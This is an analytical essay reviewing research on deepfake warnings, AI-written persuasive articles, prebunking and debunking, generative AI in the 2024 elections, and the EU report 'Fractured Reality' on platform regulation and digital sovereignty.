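*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warning people that a video is fake has more effect if they also distrust the person in it. It reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. Half of these viewers first read a warning that the video was a deepfake and its content was likely to be false.

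In the first experiment, the witness spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. The Indian accent strengthened the accusation, possibly because British listeners noticed the flaws in an artificial British voice more easily. The team had expected the Indian accent to weaken it, since earlier research had found that listeners trust foreign accents less. The warning worked about equally well with both accents.

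In the second experiment, a voice-over introduced the witness either as a respected family doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The socialite introduction made participants less likely to think the politician guilty. The warning lowered guilt ratings more when the witness was the doctor, probably because the fraud convictions had already weakened the accusation. Together, the warning and the attack on her character only halved the deepfake's effect, compared with showing the doctor's video without a warning.

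Spearing and colleagues do not recommend attacking the character of the person shown in a deepfake. That person never said the words, so the attack harms someone the forger has already wronged. The researchers ran the study to learn how people process warnings, and they suggest that people kept relying on the accusation because without it the accident had no culprit. As with the warehouse fire, another explanation might have helped, but none of these deepfake experiments included one.

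### AI-written articles

Text is easier to correct than video because a correction can rebut the argument itself. For *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), Spearing, Gile and colleagues had ChatGPT write one-sided articles supporting trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. American participants read an article and then rated how much they agreed with statements such as the claim that these tax cuts would benefit all of society.

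Some participants saw ChatGPT named as the article's author and others saw a human name. The name appeared three times, twice in bold, but which name they saw made no significant difference to how much people relied on the article. This suggests that disclosure rules may do little to change how much people rely on a text, at least on subjects most people know little about.

The first experiment, with 603 people, tested the disclaimer that ChatGPT used, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The disclaimer had no detectable effect. The team also tried prebunking (also called inoculation), which means warning people about a falsehood or a manipulative technique, and explaining it, before they meet it. Their version was a passage about the source, explaining that AI can reproduce human biases and invent facts. People who read it trusted AI less in general but relied on the article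 just as much.

The second experiment, with 620 people, used fake experts and statistics generated by ChatGPT. The prebunking passage now warned readers about such invented evidence. Other participants read a 77-word debunking after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it set out the main criticisms of the theory. Another group got both. The table gives the reduction in reliance as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. The figure for the combination and the last column are calculated from the published test statistics, assuming groups of equal size.

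| Measure | Reduction in reliance (*d*) | Share of the article's effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| Prebunking | 0.25 | 30% |
| Debunking | 0.36 | 43% |
| Both | about 0.65 | 76% |

The effect of prebunking alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.071), but neither was the difference between prebunking and debunking, so the experiment does not show that debunking is better. Combining them clearly helped. People who received both no longer differed significantly from the control group, but about a quarter of the article's original effect seems to have remained, so the researchers go too far when they write that the combination eliminated its influence entirely.

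Prebunking and debunking were both less effective than usual. The researchers cite meta-analyses with average effects of 0.43 for prebunking and 0.82 for debunking, and note that their debunking did not answer every misleading argument in the article. The debunking may have worked as a counter-argument as much as a correction of false evidence, because whether tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone is partly a matter of opinion.

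### Teaching people to protect themselves

*The Debunking Handbook 2020*, by Lewandowsky, John Cook, Ullrich Ecker and 19 other researchers, advises people who correct falsehoods to state the fact first, warn readers before mentioning the myth, mention it only once, explain how it misleads, and then repeat the fact. But fact-checks on social media often miss the people who are most vulnerable to misinformation, as *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (2025) notes.

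Prebunking that teaches people to recognise common manipulation techniques can avoid the need to answer each falsehood separately. Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden, Lewandowsky and others (2022) made short videos about five such techniques, including scapegoating and false choices between two options. They also ran videos as YouTube ads and tested about 22,600 users within a day with a single question. Those who had seen a video were better at recognising the technique by about 5 percentage points. The gain is small, but the videos are cheap and can reach millions of people. The researchers did not measure whether viewers went on to believe fewer falsehoods.

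Critics question how much such training improves judgement. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of online games that teach the same kind of lesson. They found that players became more likely to call any headline false, including true ones, but no better at telling true from false. Clark and Lewandowsky similarly found that general warnings made people doubt a genuine confession. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2021) found that the benefits of one such game lasted at least three months when they kept testing the players, but largely wore off within two months when they did not.

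Boosting means strengthening people's ability to judge information rather than steering their choices. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, including Lewandowsky, tested it on targeted ads in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (2021). Young British women looked at ten beauty ads, half written for extraverts and half for introverts, and said which ones targeted their own personality. Women who had first taken a short extraversion test and seen their result were right 90% of the time, compared with 64% in a control group.

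That comparison overstates how well the method works. Each woman had already seen a result classifying her as an extravert or an introvert, and the researchers used the same classification to mark her answers. Their second experiment is a fairer test because nobody saw a result before judging the ads. Women who completed the extraversion questionnaire got 83% right, about 15 percentage points more than those who completed an unrelated one. Reading a description of extraversion did not help, so people seem to need to think about their own personality.

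Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues did not measure whether spotting a targeted ad made it less persuasive, and the later pop-up studies suggest that the effect would be small. The pop-up told people which ads fitted their personality, yet those ads kept most of their advantage. Boosting may still work better than a pop-up, since people may trust their own conclusion more than a notice, but nobody in the group has shown this. *Psychological interventions countering misinformation in social media* (2023), a review, rated boosting as possibly the most effective type of intervention in the long run but the least viable, because it needs considerable resources and highly motivated people.

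In 2024 Lewandowsky's collaborators, researchers from 25 institutions, drew on 81 papers to compile a toolbox of nine types of intervention, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Empowering Individuals* (2024). These include debunking, fact-checking labels, prompts to think about accuracy, and lateral reading, which means leaving a page to check what other sources say about it. The toolbox does not present any one method as the answer, and the experiment on AI-written articles supports combining them. The institute acknowledges that measures aimed at individuals do not change the platforms' algorithms and financial incentives. Changing those could work better, according to the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), but measures for individuals raise fewer free-speech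 problems and depend less on the goodwill of technology companies.

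## Generative AI, platforms and the rules Lewandowsky proposes

Lewandowsky has helped to develop many tools for judging information, but he does not expect them to solve the problem. In an interview with Economic.bg, *The battle with AI generated content is about to be lost*, he said schools should teach critical thinking from an early age, but that the problem is the platforms' business model and the algorithms that keep people engaged. He wants those algorithms to be under public control.

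Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2026), in *Fractured Reality*, explain how the EU could do this. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published the report in April 2026. Lewandowsky and Mario Scharfbillig jointly led the twelve authors. The report's proposals are advice to the Commission, not Commission policy.

### What generative AI changes

Lewandowsky told Economic.bg that AI text is already almost impossible to tell from human writing, and that there will soon be no difference. This alone may have little effect on how persuasive a text is. In his group's experiment, readers relied on an article about equally whether it named ChatGPT or a person as its author. The similarity probably has more effect on how many people seem to hold an opinion. People take agreement as a sign of truth, and software that passes for human can fake agreement at almost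 no cost. Scharfbillig and colleagues describe networks of fake accounts that do this, though they add that the accounts' direct influence has so far been limited.

He also told the interviewer that AI can tailor false messages to people's personal vulnerabilities. *Fractured Reality* is more cautious, describing political microtargeting in a footnote as loosely applied in practice, with a "limited but replicable impact". This is a fair summary of the Bristol results.

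Chatbots can also mislead people without anyone lying. They predict which words are likely to come next, and they write as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right. Users may think they have learned something when they have learned nothing reliable, which Scharfbillig and colleagues call an "illusion of knowledge". Scharfbillig and colleagues expect this to get worse as platforms build chatbots into social media. The argument is plausible but has little direct evidence. They cite an audit in which OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 produced false claims in 16 of 20 trials, but the audit measured what the software would make, not what viewers thought they knew. They also write that language models do not admit ignorance, which is too sweeping, since some current models often decline to answer.

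Yet Lewandowsky also regards chatbots as part of the remedy, because they are good at talking people out of conspiracy theories. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had participants discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4. Belief fell by about 20% on average and stayed lower for at least two months. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes research suggesting that AI could counter election falsehoods as fast as they spread, which might be quick enough to matter in a campaign. But companies can also use chatbots to mislead people, and Scharfbillig and colleagues see no commercial reason for platforms to choose correction while toxic content keeps users engaged. They think the effect of AI depends largely on who runs it and how those operators make money.

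### Did AI change the 2024 elections?

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that generative AI did not disrupt the elections of 2024 and that the widespread fear that it would was exaggerated from the start. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-made content. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms around that year's elections.

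Simon and Altay also explain why they expected this. A falsehood has no effect until somebody sees it, and AI makes content cheaper to produce without giving voters more time to look at it. People who want false stories could already find plenty. The stories don't need to be well made either, because an old photograph with a new caption is enough if it supports what the audience already thinks. And AI cannot easily make people trust an unknown source as much as a familiar one.

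*Fractured Reality* is consistent with the record of 2024, finding little evidence so far that the technology was a "game changer" at the polls. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite a study that found AI "incidents" in 80% of 50 democracies voting that year, but the study counted any political use of generative AI, harmful or not. The agreement is less surprising given that Altay co-wrote the report, as did Amy Orben, who coined the phrase "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics" that Simon and Altay use to explain the alarm.

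Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, there would be signs such as discrepancies in the polls. That is a good argument against a large effect, but a one-point shift can decide a close election and would disappear in ordinary polling error. They accept that subtle effects remain possible. In 2025 they wrote that AI was not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, but in newer experiments it has beaten expert human persuaders. Their point about attention has held up better, since eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot barely moved opinion.

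They also criticise the Bristol targeting study for asking people how persuasive an ad was, and say that such studies find much larger effects than studies of attitude change. The warning is sound in general but applies poorly here because the Bristol effect was tiny.

A deeper disagreement is about the volume of AI content. Simon and Altay doubt that a flood of it will confuse people who get their news from a few trusted sources. Scharfbillig and colleagues think the volume does harm even if nobody believes the falsehoods, because scandals pass so quickly that voters stop holding politicians to account. They cite a 32% fall in the lifetime of popular Twitter topics between 2013 and 2016. This fall predates generative AI and measures attention rather than accountability, so it supports only the first step of their argument, that public attention moves on quickly.

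They also disagree about when to act. *Fractured Reality* adopts a standard of "minimum viable evidence", which means testing remedies for a possible harm before rigorous research has established that harm. Simon and Altay worry that alarm about AI draws attention away from older threats, such as the intimidation of election officials. However, AI and these older threats may be connected. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that misinformation increasingly exposes election officials to threats of violence, and that AI-supported conspiracy theories are partly to blame.

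### Why Lewandowsky starts with the system

Lewandowsky proposed redesigning online environments well before ChatGPT existed. In *Beyond Misinformation* (2017), he, Ullrich Ecker and John Cook called for "technocognition", which means designing information technology around the psychology of how people think, so that good information spreads more easily than bad. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, Lewandowsky, Cass Sunstein and Ralph Hertwig (2020) applied the idea to the choices people make online, suggesting, for example, that platforms show readers where a story came from and how it had spread. *Citizens versus the Internet* (2020), which he wrote with Anastasia Kozyreva and Hertwig, gave individuals a larger role by combining better design with mental tools that people can learn.

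*Technology and Democracy* (2020), the EU report he led, identified four pressure points between platforms and human thinking: the attention economy, how platforms present choices, the algorithms that select content, and misinformation. With Peter Pomerantsev (2022), he stressed that platforms have far more power than their users and sketched principles for a more democratic internet.

His paper with Ronald Robertson and Renée DiResta (2024) describes "human-algorithm entanglement", in which a feed adapts to what a user clicks on and the user can click only on what the feed offers. An outsider who sees only the clicks cannot tell how far they reflect what the user wants. This makes it hard to blame users for what they read or to prove that the algorithm is at fault.

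By 2026 the emphasis had moved firmly to the system. Scharfbillig and colleagues call it misleading to blame individuals for being misinformed. They cite a large comparison in which almost all of nine measures aimed at individuals improved people's judgement, but they think the business model outweighs these gains.

### Taxing digital advertising

Platforms earn more from advertising the longer people stay, so Scharfbillig and colleagues suggest taxing that income at higher rates for larger companies. They cite a proposal by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson for a 50% tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million. A platform with $10 billion in such revenue would pay $4.75 billion. The tax would make subscriptions more attractive, and a platform funded by subscriptions has to satisfy its users, not just hold their attention. Officials would also not need to judge individual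 posts to apply the tax.

The report describes no trial of such a tax, and the incentive may be weaker than it looks. A platform that keeps half of each additional advertising dollar still gains by holding people's attention for longer, so the tax works only if another source of income pays better. Companies may also pass the cost on, as Google did when it added a 2% fee to ads shown in Britain after the government introduced a digital services tax. Scharfbillig and colleagues give Reddit as an example of a platform outside the engagement model, where users are more likely to see diverse content. But Reddit also gets most of its income from advertising, so how a platform ranks posts may matter more than how it is funded.

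The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that subscriptions exclude people who cannot afford them. They also suggest a version that would tax platforms according to how much harmful content auditors find in a sample of posts, much as a government might tax a factory on the toxicity of its waste. This version targets the harm more directly, but it loses the original tax's best feature, which is that nobody has to decide what counts as harmful.

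### Letting users choose the algorithm

People stay on platforms they dislike because their friends are there. Interoperability, the ability of different services to exchange data, would let them move to a rival and stay in touch, just as people can email each other through different providers. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires this of the largest messaging services, and the Commission has to assess whether to extend the rule to social networks.

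An "in situ data right" would go further by entitling users to bring an algorithm of their choice to the place where a platform stores their data. For instance, a user could stay on Facebook and let another company rank the posts. Every provider, including the platform itself, would need the user's permission, so the platform could not negotiate this without the user.

Some evidence suggests that ranking posts differently can reduce partisan hostility. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered people's feeds on X to move antidemocratic and hostile partisan posts lower down. Participants' feelings towards the opposing party improved by about two points on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as such feelings had worsened in the United States over three years. An earlier experiment replaced Facebook's algorithm with a chronological feed during the 2020 election and found no drop in polarisation.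 Scharfbillig and colleagues respond that Facebook changed the comparison group's feed during the study to reduce misinformation, and that removing an algorithm may not undo the polarisation it has already caused.

But in Piccardi's experiment the researchers chose the ranking. Users with a free choice might prefer to see posts they agree with. *Fractured Reality* itself provides the best evidence for this. In data on about 208 million Facebook users, roughly a third of the political segregation in news came from the algorithm and two thirds from people's own preference for content they agreed with. Privacy is also a problem, because a feed contains posts by friends who have not agreed to share them with another company. Cambridge Analytica obtained much of its data through an app that collected information about users' friends.

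### Cutting off the money, and who decides what is false

Misinformation can be profitable, so Scharfbillig and colleagues want platforms and advertising firms to withhold revenue from those who spread clearly identified misinformation. Firms that distribute ads would also have to give advertisers tools to avoid sites that publish it. The report cites NewsGuard's estimate that leading brands spend $2.6 billion a year advertising on misinformation sites. That is about eleven times the $235 million estimate in Kozyreva and colleagues' earlier paper, presumably because the estimates cover different sites.

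Both figures are evidence that money reaches these sites, but not that cutting it off would reduce misinformation. The nearest evidence is on visibility, from a search engine experiment across ten countries in which ranking unreliable sites lower reduced engagement with misinformation by more than half. Cutting off revenue would do little to stop false claims by politicians, who seldom lie for advertising money, or content that misleads without being false. One study of Facebook estimated that accurate but misleading posts did 46 times as much to make Americans hesitant about vaccines as posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false.

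Any such rule requires someone to identify misinformation, and critics say this lets officials decide what is true. In Munich in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance called "misinformation" a "Soviet-era" word that entrenched interests use against people who disagree with them.

Kozyreva, Stefan Herzog, Lewandowsky and others (2023) studied what the public wants in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*. They showed 2,564 Americans hypothetical social media posts and asked whether they would remove each post and penalise the account. The researchers randomly varied details such as the account's political leaning and number of followers, the harm the post had caused and whether the person had done it before. Participants chose to remove the post in most cases:

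| Subject of the false post | Share of cases in which participants removed it |
|---|---|
| Holocaust denial | 71% |
| Election denial | 69% |
| Vaccines | 66% |
| Climate change denial | 58% |

Participants were more willing to act if the harm was severe or the offence was repeated, and more reluctant to suspend an account than to remove a post. The account's politics and number of followers made little difference. Republicans were less willing to remove posts than Democrats.

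The experiment is good evidence that many Americans accept limits on harmful falsehoods. But it does not answer Vance, because the researchers picked claims that were clearly false and participants never had to say who should judge the doubtful ones. Majority support also doesn't settle a question of free speech, since the right exists largely to protect unpopular speakers.

Scharfbillig and colleagues point to safeguards in existing law. Under the Digital Services Act, users can appeal when a platform removes their posts, and platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. The appeals work, but about 50 million reversals also suggest that platforms make many mistakes. The report also cites a German law on illegal posts that made tweets about refugees nearly 30% less toxic without detectably chilling free expression. That law dealt with illegal speech such as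 incitement, which courts have long experience in defining, so its success is weak evidence of how rules on falsehood would work.

Another of their ideas is that speakers could stake money on a claim and lose it if a jury of ordinary users, rather than officials, found the claim false. In one experiment, participants who could vouch for a headline's accuracy shared considerably more true headlines than false ones, whereas those who earned money for interesting headlines shared more false ones. The report acknowledges that rich speakers might absorb the losses. It also suggests that citizens' assemblies could help rate the credibility of websites, and that platforms could adjust their algorithms to those ratings. Vance's charge has more force against this proposal, because a public body would influence which publishers people see, even if its members were not officials.

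### A "CERN for Data and Democracy"

Many of these disputes persist because platforms hold the data. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, for example, researchers depended on a company that could change its product halfway through. Scharfbillig and colleagues propose a European research centre, named after the physics laboratory CERN, that would pool the work of scattered teams. It would study platforms on an industrial scale and test alternative algorithms.

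The case for better access to data is strong. Saleth and colleagues, for example, relied on the Digital Services Act to obtain German politicians' later tweets. But a large laboratory cannot study data that companies withhold, and the report expresses doubt that platforms will comply with the spirit of the new access rules. It describes the centre in a few sentences and gives it neither a budget nor any power to demand data. Still, the centre depends less than the other four proposals on who is right about AI and elections, since both sides want better evidence.

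### European digital sovereignty

Lewandowsky's most urgent demand is for digital sovereignty, meaning European control over the digital infrastructure and platforms that Europeans depend on. He told Economic.bg that "a dozen plutocrats in Silicon Valley" should no longer shape what 450 million Europeans read. *Fractured Reality* recommends European cloud services and AI models, with public bodies helping create a market for them through their purchases, which total about €2 trillion a year. It also recommends social media built on open protocols, which are shared technical rules that let many companies run connected services. No single owner could then shut the network down or control what everyone sees.

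As evidence of the risk, the report cites a study of more than 18 billion tweets, which found that the quality of the news sources people shared fell sharply after Twitter changed owners in October 2022. It also cites an analysis, not yet peer-reviewed, of what X and TikTok recommended to users around Germany's 2025 election. About half of the recommended content related to the far-right AfD, compared with 15% for the conservative CDU/CSU, the next most recommended party. The Twitter study supports the concern about owners. The German figures are harder to interpret, because X and TikTok had different owners and both favoured AfD content. Algorithms that reward engagement could produce this pattern without any foreign intention, and a European company could build the same algorithms.

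Scharfbillig and colleagues recognise this objection and warn that Europe could replicate the same problems on its own platforms unless the business model changes too. They have a weaker answer to the problem of getting people to move. The open networks they recommend include the one Bluesky uses, yet they also name Bluesky and X as "echo platforms", whose users have sorted themselves by political outlook. An open protocol would stop one owner from controlling the conversation, but it would not bring those users back together.

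They nonetheless call digital autonomy a necessary condition for democratic survival. The survey of experts in their report gives that claim only modest support. When asked for the EU's most urgent tasks, 18% of the experts named antitrust enforcement and digital sovereignty, while 25% named regulating platforms and AI. Scharfbillig and colleagues argue that most of the other popular answers also imply sovereignty. But the EU already regulates American platforms without owning them, and the same share of experts (18%) asked it to enforce its existing digital laws.
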